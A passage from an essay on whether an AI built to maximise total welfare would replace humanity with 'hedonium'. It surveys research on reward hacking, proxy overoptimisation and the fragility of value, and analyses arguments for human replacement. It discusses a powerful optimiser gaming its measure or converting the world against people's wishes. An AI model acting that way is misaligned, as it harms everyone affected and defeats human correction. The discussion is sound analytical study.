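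However, the scenario requires much more than a mistake about human happiness. Suppose that each unit of resources devoted to people really produces −1 unit of pleasure, but that hedonium still produces 50. The best world is then full of hedonium. An empty world is best only if *no possible* mind has more pleasure than suffering. Shulman and Bostrom's points about evolution count against this, because they trace much of our suffering to natural selection, which need not shape a designed mind.

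The empty world is a more plausible result of a different theory, on which suffering is bad but pleasure has no value. No amount of hedonium would then be better than an empty world. Existing people would die under either theory, and whether hedonium or nothing replaced them would depend only on whether pleasure has value.

### When the goal is slightly wrong

Bostrom's AI takes only shortcuts that preserve what it defines as pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the AI may replace a conscious mind with a list of stored answers that feels nothing.

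Suppose the system's measure of pleasure is right about people and real hedonium, but gives a score of 60 per unit of resources to a pattern of computation that has no feelings. The system will devote all 100 units of resources to the pattern and record a total of 6,000, when the true total is 0. The engineers could have tested the measure on every living creature and found no error, because nothing like the pattern existed until the system looked for the highest score.

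Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Short waiting times, for example, are a reasonable sign of good hospital care before anyone tries to reduce them, but a hospital that rewards them may get them by turning difficult patients away.

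An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why a little optimisation can help while a lot does harm. A model gives three kinds of answer. The first two each make up 49 per cent of its answers, and people find them acceptable in 90 and 60 per cent of cases respectively. The third makes up 2 per cent, and people accept it in only 40 per cent of cases. Engineers train the model on a score that gives 60 per cent of the weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature, which only the third kind has. The three kinds therefore score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

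Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Before training, people accept 74 per cent of the model's answers. With λ = 0.1 they accept 82 per cent, because the model has mostly moved from the mediocre answer to the good one. With λ = 0.01 the model gives the rare answer almost every time, and acceptance falls to 40 per cent.

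### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result about incomplete goals. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximises a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what the person wants) that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

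They show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the robot's score, so the robot would not yet have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. With invented starting figures, the system could move through these stages:

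| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, because the system is improving things that had been neglected. Then the true value falls below where it started, while the proxy keeps rising. Designers who stopped checking before the fall would conclude that they had chosen a good proxy.

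The loss is modest here because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls below *any* level one cares to name:

1. Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of any attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before, and some technical assumptions are met.

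Whether the result counts against a hedonistic AI depends on which theory of welfare is true. If hedonism is true and the engineers have defined pleasure correctly, the goal leaves out nothing of value. A universe of hedonium could then be a complete success, because reducing friendship and knowledge to their minimum would be no loss in itself. If pluralism is true, pleasure is a proxy that omits most of what matters, so the theorem applies and the same universe could be an extreme case of Goodhart's law.

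In this model, two design changes can prevent the loss. The robot can keep every omitted attribute at its present level, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Or people can keep revising the proxy, which works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Revision also requires a robot that lets people change its goal.

### Measurements from language models

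*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in models based on GPT-3. Companies often train language models to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. Since human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model to score highly on these proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

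They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score R:

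- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

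Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An option that scores 10 above average will then have a true value about 5 above average. That is lower than its score, but options with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A welfare measure trained on humans and animals would have the same problem with hedonium.

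The gold standard in this experiment was another model, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, the results do not capture any gap between the judgements people give and what they really want. That gap could be larger for welfare, since nobody can say with confidence how happy a mouse is, let alone a mind that no one has built.

### Rare but enormous errors

The harm errors do depends on how large the rare ones are. Wealth has a heavy tail, which means extreme values are rare but much less rare than they would be on a bell curve. If two people's fortunes add up to ten billion pounds, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height has a light tail, so if two men's heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall.

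Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this to proxies. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider only options that score above a threshold, which they raise without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently light tail, and there is no limit to how good options can be, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the options above the threshold are those with the largest errors, and their expected true value returns to the average for all options.

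Many developers try to limit overoptimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one whose score is a million points too high. This raises its average score by about 10, but the penalty may be small because its overall behaviour has hardly changed.

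"Catastrophic" here means only that the model does no better than it did without optimisation, though it need not do worse. But if a system used up the world's resources in pursuit of a high score and gained nothing, those resources would be lost.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores mostly looked light-tailed. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, they should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because the errors are not independent, since answers with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

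Errors about welfare may have heavier tails. To estimate the welfare in some use of resources, a system might multiply the number of minds by how long they live, how intensely they feel and how much their feelings count. If it is uncertain about each of these by a factor of ten or more, the product can be wrong by a factor of many thousands. Multiplying many uncertain quantities also tends to produce a heavy-tailed distribution. But true welfare could also vary by a factor of many thousands between different uses of the same resources. Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires the error to have a heavier tail than the true value, and nobody knows whether it would.

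### What researchers have found since

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods other than those Gao and colleagues studied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that their reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes overoptimisation as persisting across these methods.

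The proxy can also rise without bringing any benefit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment with legal reasoning models in which the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 uses of the reward function, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far engineers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They found that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

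√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation.

The formula implies that returns to data diminish quickly. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, such as from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. If engineers let K grow much beyond log M, they gain nothing more and risk overoptimising. This is a problem for an AI that searches over ways to remake the world, because people can supply few useful comparisons between kinds of mind that nobody has ever met. The formula assumes that the true values of answers follow a bell curve, though, and the values of possible futures may be distributed quite differently. Aouad and colleagues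 also cite Marklund and colleagues (2026), who find that an agent optimising an objective over a large set of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

Other recent work tries to control the extreme scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that choosing the best of several answers can turn into reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted, and that when this happens depends strongly on the tail of the proxy's scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the usual penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare answers. They prove that this penalty limits how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score. In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, it also kept the proxy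 closer to the gold score than the usual penalty did. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead studies how to use a limited number of correct judgements to repair the proxy before anyone optimises it. Repairing a measure of welfare this way would require some correct judgements to start from.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in a reward by their effect on training. Giving a bad answer a high score can lead to reward hacking, and giving it a mediocre score can slow training, but other errors help. So a measure of welfare doesn't need to be perfect everywhere, but it has to avoid giving its highest scores to bad outcomes. A system that searches harder will consider more outcomes that the measure could overrate in this way.

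### Which assumptions produce these results?

The extreme outcomes depend on several assumptions that designers could reject separately.

Value rises in proportion to total welfare, without an upper limit. The proportionality produces the corner solution, in which all resources go to one use, and the lack of a limit affects which risks the system will take. Suppose it can leave the world as it is, with a total of 100, or attempt a conversion that would yield 5,000 if it worked and destroy everything if it failed. The attempt has the higher expected total whenever its chance of success is above 2 per cent. If the system valued no outcome at more than 200, it would need a chance above 50 per cent, but it would still carry out the conversion if success were certain.

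This section assumes that the system has great power. A utilitarian with a modest budget can't make hedonium, and the best she can do may be to pay for vaccines or improve the lives of farm animals. A weak system with the same goal might do nothing that her neighbours would object to. Its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power, even if it hid nothing.

A system that only maximises total welfare has no other restraint. If it also refused to kill people or take their property, it could not carry out Bostrom's scenario, however much pleasure it expected the scenario to produce.

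Current language models don't fit this description well. In the standard training from human feedback that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model scores answers rather than states of the universe, and no part of the procedure calculates total welfare. Even when Anthropic researchers trained an assistant to do what is best for humanity, they rewarded answers that another model preferred.

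Goodhart's law does apply to these systems, as the experiments on reward models show, but on a much smaller scale. A chatbot that overoptimises its reward may give long or evasive answers. Using this kind of training to make a chatbot advocate universal benevolence would not produce Bostrom's AI. An engineer would come closer by giving an autonomous agent a numerical estimate of total welfare, letting it search through long plans for the highest estimate, and removing every other restriction on its actions.

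## Would a universe of hedonium be a loss?

If hedonism is true, a universe full of hedonium could be the best possible outcome. Many people would still call it a catastrophe, even if the pleasure were real and nobody had died to make room for it. Engineers who made hedonistic utilitarianism the only goal of a powerful system would be assuming that these people are wrong.

### A long list of goods

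Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, is a prominent critic of simple goals for AI. In *Complexity of value* (2016), he defends the thesis that human values have no short description. If he is right, an AI that could learn nothing further from people would need a very long program specifying its goals to do anything like the right thing.

He begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, freedom, achievement, novelty and a good reputation.

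A hedonist may reply that people want the rest of the list only because it brings them pleasure. Yudkowsky tests such claims by asking what someone who wanted only pleasure would do with much more power. A weak system that optimized only for happiness might give people more freedom, because freedom usually makes them a little happier. A powerful one could set their brains directly to maximum happiness and would have no reason to give them freedom. If this outcome seems to lack something, we value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

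Yudkowsky also has a mathematical reason to doubt that all these values reduce to one principle. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings that are k bits shorter, so at most one string in 2ᵏ can have a description k bits shorter than itself. When k is 10, that is one string in 1,024. Most long strings therefore have no short description.

This is weak evidence about values, because it concerns strings picked at random. A table of the planets' positions over a thousand years would fill many volumes, yet Newton's laws compress most of it into a few lines. Yudkowsky himself thinks that finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for solving problems such as where to find fruit, and this gave them enough of that core to discover general relativity. He denies that morality has a similar core, but de Lazari-Radek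 and Singer think it does, and that impartial benevolence is a large part of it.

A hedonist can also accept the thesis as a description of human psychology. People want many things, but it doesn't follow that all those things are good. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can firmly establish the thesis without first settling what makes anything valuable.

### What one omission could cost

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim. He thinks that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality in detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth. He is not asking for a future that looks human. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks that some values are so important that losing just one of them would ruin everything else. He gives three examples:

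- *Boredom.* A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.
- *Contact with reality.* A mind might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so.
- *Consciousness.* A machine might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible.

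The example most relevant to hedonium is boredom, which *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) discusses further. People want novelty in what they do and learn, but not in everything, since nobody minds taking the same breath again. Playing one level of a video game forever would be intolerable, even if a few pixels changed colour each time.

An intelligent system might never get bored. It would need to try new things to find better options, but it could do that without valuing novelty for its own sake. Suppose you eat every day at a restaurant that you rate 8 out of 10. A new one has a 10 per cent chance of being a 9 and otherwise will be a 3. If it is a 9, you gain 1 point on each of your n remaining days. If it is a 3, you lose 5 points once and go back to the old place. The expected gain is 0.1n and the expected loss is 4.5, so trying the new restaurant is worthwhile only if you have more than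 45 days left. A system with billions of years ahead would explore for much longer, but once it was unlikely to find anything better, it would stop and repeat the best thing it had found. Yudkowsky suggests that aliens without our kind of boredom might repeat the most exciting level of their best game, or turn themselves into "orgasmium", another word for hedonium.

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* doubts that people care this much about novelty, because many happily repeat the same approach for years if it keeps bringing them money and status.

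It is also unclear who would lose anything if one moment filled the universe. A mind that forgot each repetition would never feel bored, and if a trillion minds each had the moment once, none of them would repeat anything. A critic could say that each mind misses the longer and more varied life it might have had, but this objection does not apply to a trillion copies of one long, varied and excellent life. To object to those copies, the critic has to say that variety makes a universe better even if it is better for nobody in it. Impartial benevolence gives no weight to such a value, because it is concerned only with what is good *for* someone. The boredom example can therefore count against impartial benevolence even when the theory of welfare is not hedonism.

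The fragility argument may also prove too much. People differ in their values, and some care much less than others about novelty or truth. If a powerful system that lacked one of your values would create a nearly worthless future, a system that perfectly served your neighbour might do so too.

### Where the separate goods came from

Natural selection "cares" about only one thing, in the sense that genes spread if they leave more copies. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how this single criterion could have produced creatures that want so many things:

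1. No animal could aim at spreading its genes, because it could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help it have offspring in summer. Nobody even had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.
2. Selection instead favoured brains that rewarded animals for nearer things that usually led to offspring, such as sweet food, sex, status, allies and useful discoveries.
3. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these things. It would have taken far more evolutionary change to replace all the old rewards with the single goal of reproduction.
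4. We therefore still want these things when they do nothing for our genes. People have sex with contraception and listen to Bach.

This explanation of why people value many different things is ideal for a debunker, because it does not assume that any of them is good. Yudkowsky prefers a future with many kinds of good to one full of efficient replicators. He admits that evolution also gave him the tastes behind this preference, but answers "So what?"

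In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that anyone who wants to improve on human values needs a standard of improvement, and that this standard will also be a human value. He does not want to freeze our present values, and in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) he recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection.

If value depends on our attitudes, "So what?" is a good answer to the claim that evolution shaped our values, but it isn't if moral realism is true. Someone who believes that knowledge and friendship would be good whatever anyone thought of them still has to explain how selection led us to value the right things.

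### The experience machine

Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you would not remember this, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experience matters, and the machine offers better experiences than the world does, you should plug in for life. Many people say they would refuse. Nozick thought this was because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it.

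Yudkowsky describes a smaller version in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon provide the joy of scientific discovery, and that actual discoveries would not be able to compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take such pills. He agrees that people want happiness from a discovery, but denies that it is the only thing they want. Similarly, someone who takes a painkiller and then writes an essay wanted both to get rid of her headache and to write the essay.

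He does not think discoveries matter apart from anyone's experience either. He thinks a screen showing beautiful pictures in a locked room would have no value, and that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it.

Hedonists have several replies. Greene and Singer have suggested that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. If people learned that they had been in the machine all along, and that their real lives were much less pleasant, many might choose to stay. That would be surprising if contact with reality mattered to them as much as Nozick thought. People may also imagine the machine breaking down, which the example rules out, or worry about leaving their families, which a hedonist can accept as a reason to refuse.

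In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble accepts that the experience machine is one of three objections that have left hedonism with few supporters. He bases his defence on the "experience requirement", the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects what that being's experience is like. By this requirement, a friend who mocks you behind your back has not harmed you if you never find out and it never changes how anyone treats you.

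Many people will find that hard to believe, so the requirement is itself an intuition that a critic can reject. It also does not settle which features of experience are good. A person could accept it and still think that understanding a proof is better for her than an equally pleasant warm bath.

Hedonium is harder to accept than the experience machine. Someone in the machine has a whole life of apparent friendships, setbacks and discoveries, whereas hedonium might contain only a pleasant feeling. A person could therefore choose the machine and still be appalled by hedonium.

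The critics also need to decide whether bare pleasure, without knowledge, friendship or anything else on Frankena's list, has any value. Suppose it has one per cent of the value that the same pleasure has in a full human life. Hedonium is still the better use of resources if it produces more than 100 times as much pleasure per unit as human lives do, and Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect a large gap. To conclude that hedonium would be a loss, a critic who believes in many goods must therefore also hold that bare pleasure is worth nothing, or that each additional amount of it adds less value than the last.

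### Would people want it on reflection?

Some people accept the outcome. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* sees no reason not to become orgasmium, at least after we have met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

Others argue, without relying on moral realism, that nearly everyone would want hedonium if they understood their own desires. In a country whose only banknote was worth one pound, people would get used to judging money by the size of the pile, and a visitor might have trouble persuading them to choose a thin stack of hundreds. Defenders think we similarly confuse variety and human beings with happiness, because both have always accompanied the happiness we know.

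To test whether variety matters in itself, we can compare ten seconds on a beach with five seconds there followed by five at a waterfall, where every second is equally pleasant. If the second option still seems better, you may be imagining a small thrill when the scene changes, but that thrill is already included in the pleasure we assumed to be equal. Defenders of hedonium then compare an ordinary happy life with an equally long life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss. They expect us to prefer the wall once we stop counting the pleasures of variety twice.

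The beach example shows how easy it is to count a pleasure twice, but not that everyone who prefers variety makes this mistake. If a defender insists that they all do, whatever they report after careful thought, no evidence could count against her claim about what people want.

The defence also includes a theoretical argument that a complete account of everyone's experiences would cover everything that matters about an outcome, and that the outcome's value must therefore be the sum of the values of its separate moments. This doesn't follow, even if only experience matters, because a complete account would also cover whether the experiences are all alike. Someone could hold that only experience matters and still prefer a universe in which experiences differ.

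### Does debunking settle the dispute?

The hedonist claims that hedonium would be the best use of the universe. A great many people strongly disagree, so the burden is initially on her to explain why they are wrong.

The hedonist can use evolution to explain our aversion to a universe of hedonium. Our ancestors did better if they explored, looked after their companions and preferred real food to daydreams of it. Selection would therefore have made us dislike repetition, isolation and illusion, whether or not these are bad in themselves. No ancestor encountered hedonium, so the hedonist has to say that our reaction to it is a by-product of these dislikes. This is plausible, and Yudkowsky's own account of boredom supports it. The critic then has to show that the reaction has some better support.

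The critic can reply that the conviction that pleasure is good has an equally suspicious origin. On Yudkowsky's account, rewards such as the taste of sugar exist because they once led animals to leave more offspring. Kahane makes the same point about pain. The hedonist must then explain why this conviction should be exempt from debunking.

Her best answer is probably Sinhababu's view that we discover the goodness of pleasure by attending to what it is like. If this works, it shows that pleasure is good, but the case for hedonium also requires that *nothing else* is good. We cannot learn that friendship has no value beyond the feelings it brings by attending to those feelings.

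The hedonist can say that we should not believe in goods we have no reliable way to detect. That rule is reasonable, but it does not show that friendship has no value in itself. Someone about to replace every friendship in the universe needs to be confident that it has none, so the burden of proof stays with the hedonist. She also has to meet it for every item on Frankena's list, and natural selection explains some of them, such as the love of beautiful proofs, much less directly than others.

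The critic can also argue that if premises imply something incredible, we may have better reason to reject a premise than to accept the conclusion. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, each with a probability of 80 per cent, and together they imply that hedonium would be no loss. The probability that all three are true is about 51 per cent, and the conclusion must be at least that probable. The critic therefore can't consistently accept these figures and also be 90 per cent sure that hedonium *would* be a loss. She has to change at least one figure, but consistency doesn't require her to change any particular one.

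The hedonist will say that we should discard the 90 per cent, since it came from the reaction that her argument has just discredited. She would be right if she had already established the debunking argument. But if she is only about half sure that it succeeds, the reaction should keep some weight as evidence and can count against her other premises, though the critic can't give it full weight either.

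Past moral mistakes do not support either side. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that most people since the start of agriculture have lived in societies with evils such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that these were often not obviously wrong even to their victims. So strong, widespread moral feelings can be wrong. But people have also done terrible things because they accepted an argument for ignoring their revulsion.

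Debunking therefore leaves the dispute unresolved. It gives us some reason to distrust our horror at hedonium, and about as much to distrust the conviction that makes hedonium attractive. The hedonist has more to prove, because the critic needs only one other real good that no amount of bare pleasure can replace.

### Pleasure, happy lives and our own kind

People who object to hedonium may be objecting to very different things, and their objections rule out different futures.

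Some people object to maximising pleasure because they want as many happy *lives* as possible. At present these aims nearly coincide, since only creatures with lives feel pleasure. They would differ if engineers could produce pleasure without a life, such as the joy of reaching a summit without a climber. Someone who wants happy lives could welcome a universe of simulated people who learn, remember and love each other, but see no value in a universe of joy that isn't part of anyone's life.

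A hedonist might try to agree with her by saying that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. But if pleasure is the only good, it is hard to see why being part of a life should matter. The most likely explanation is that something else about lives is also good, in which case hedonism is false.

Other people would object even to a universe that contained as many happy lives as possible. The happy lives that require the fewest resources might be short, nearly identical or only mildly pleasant. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that theories of population ethics differ on the value of such a future. On the total view, vast numbers of modestly happy beings could be ideal. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. With a threshold of 10, a trillion lives at a welfare of 5 would make the universe worse by 5 trillion, even though each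 being was glad to be alive.

The last objection is to impartiality itself. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the world far better for those who come after us, we have a strong moral reason to make it.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
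3. Such creatures could have better lives than humans.
4. So we should bring our species to an end and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller's successors could have friendships, knowledge and varied lives, so his argument is not one for hedonium, and someone who thinks that pleasure is not enough need not object to them for that reason. The premise about a small sacrifice seems to rule out killing people, and it fits better with people gradually ceasing to have children.

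But the loss may not be small. Many people want to have children, and care whether humanity survives them. These wishes, or the unhappiness of frustrating them, count under impartial benevolence, but they could hardly outweigh millions of years of better lives for a much larger population. So someone who accepts the principle will find it hard to reject Shiller's conclusion if his factual premises are true.

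*Why I am not a successionist* rejects this way of thinking. Its author would never agree to sterilise or kill his family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and he feels the same about humanity. He says that biology has hardwired this preference in him. A debunker will object, because she thinks the evolutionary origin of favouring one's own kind discredits it. Her objection doesn't affect him if he is only reporting what he wants and will act to protect, but he needs another argument if he means that replacing humanity would be *wrong* as an independent moral truth.

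His objection applies to any successors, however rich their lives. It would not apply to hedonium in a distant galaxy that humans never wanted to use. A person who would be glad to learn of such hedonium agrees with the hedonist that pleasure by itself is worth having, and objects only to giving up humanity for it.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* sorts views about human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what the universe would lack afterward. A hedonist who held a further-loss view would see no such loss if hedonium replaced us. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity ceased to exist.

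### Two ways to lose nearly everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and abundance, all wonderfully happy. There is no war, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. Most of us would be delighted with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close it would come to the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

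Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of futures. If a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed alternative, then the best future is more than twice as good as that alternative. They conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that very few futures would achieve even half the value of the best one unless people deliberately aimed at it. They conclude this even though it seems absurd to risk a common-sense utopia on a coin toss.

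The clearest case is a linear view, on which value grows in proportion to the resources used well. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If the other galaxies went to waste, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Using all the galaxies would not be enough either, because the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other kinds of mind might have experiences far more intense than any of ours.

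A view can be fussy even if it places little weight on size. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future that scores 0.9 on each of five factors has a value of about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the value falls to about 0.07, although the average score is still 0.74. If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average value is about 0.03, and even the best future in a thousand reaches only 0.48. This model illustrates Yudkowsky's fragility claim mathematically but doesn't support it, because it assumes that the factors multiply.

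Putting an upper limit on value can leave a view fussy or give it strange implications, depending on how we apply the limit. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around a single star already achieves more than half of the maximum value. If suffering counts in the same way, a single star system full of suffering does more than half of the greatest possible harm, and would cancel more than half of the value of an otherwise perfect universe. If we instead subtract all the suffering from all the happiness *before* applying the limit, the view is much easier to satisfy. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness would together be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

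Linear views have strange implications too. On these views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our own solar system. Many people would take this as a reason to reject linear views, which are also the views that make hedonium most attractive.

Disagreement about welfare can lead to just as great a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If knowledge and friendship matter, this future may lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of rich human lives would waste resources that could have supported far more happiness.

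The figures from the earlier example show both risks. A unit of resources supports 1 unit of pleasure in human lives or 50 as hedonium, and there are 100 units of resources. Suppose that, if hedonism is false, bare pleasure is worth nothing and human lives are the best use of resources:

| What fills the universe | Share of the best outcome if hedonism is true | Share of the best outcome if hedonism is false |
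|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 100% | 0% |
| Varied human lives | 2% | 100% |

If hedonism were true, human lives would still contain just as much happiness, so they would not become bad. But someone who chose them would have given up 98 per cent of what she could have achieved.

How confident in hedonism a person must be before she should prefer hedonium depends on how she compares value across theories. Let p be the probability that hedonism is true. If she treats the best outcome under each theory as equally important, hedonium has an expected value of p and human lives have an expected value of 0.02p + (1 − p), so hedonium is better if p is greater than about 0.505. If she instead counts a unit of human life as equally valuable under both theories, hedonium has an expected value of 5,000p, against 100 for human lives, and is better if p is greater than 0.02. In the survey of philosophers,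 13 per cent of those who answered the question about welfare favoured hedonism. A person who gave hedonism a 13 per cent probability would choose human lives by the first method and hedonium by the second.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find comparisons between moral theories very difficult and draw no firm conclusion, but they reject methods like the first. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using such a method would then have had to cut the weight of theories with no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, merely because there was more space. The second method is hardly safe either, since it lets a theory win just because more would be at stake if it were true. A critic could use it against hedonism by claiming that a friendship is worth thousands of times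 as much as the pleasure it contains.

The two mistakes differ in how easily people could correct them. A civilisation of varied human lives that later became convinced of hedonism could still turn its remaining resources into hedonium. A universe of hedonium would contain no one who could reconsider, and as Yudkowsky says of values in general, once nobody holds them, nothing is left to want them back. This favours keeping human lives for now, even for someone who thinks hedonism is probably true, provided that waiting uses up only a small part of the available resources. The argument also assumes that the civilisation can still change its mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so before thinking them through, and that the first settlers in space might claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

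## Can the principle be kept while its extreme results are prevented?

An engineer may want a system that cares equally about everyone but does not fill the universe with hedonium. She could change what the system counts as good, restrict what it may do, limit how hard it optimises, or let someone else decide. Each option has a drawback. Most make the target less simple, and several rely on moral intuitions that the debunking argument was meant to discredit.

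### Adding other goods

The engineer could keep impartiality and change the theory of welfare, so that knowledge, friendship and freedom also make a life go well. Hedonium would then lack most of what matters. But a longer list of goods does not help if the system just adds them up, as in the earlier example of pleasure and friendship. She also has to give each good diminishing returns, or make the goods worthless without each other. Even then, the system might replace people with digital minds.

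She would also need to be very precise. Forethought lists some questions that such a theory leaves open: which goods to include, how to trade them off, and the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage one error could do. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people give each state a value between 0 and 1. Training ensures that the agent's values match theirs in all but a small share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, one mismatch is enough for a catastrophe, meaning that a sufficiently powerful agent brings about the worst state available.

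Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings as follows, and an agent could agree with them about three:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
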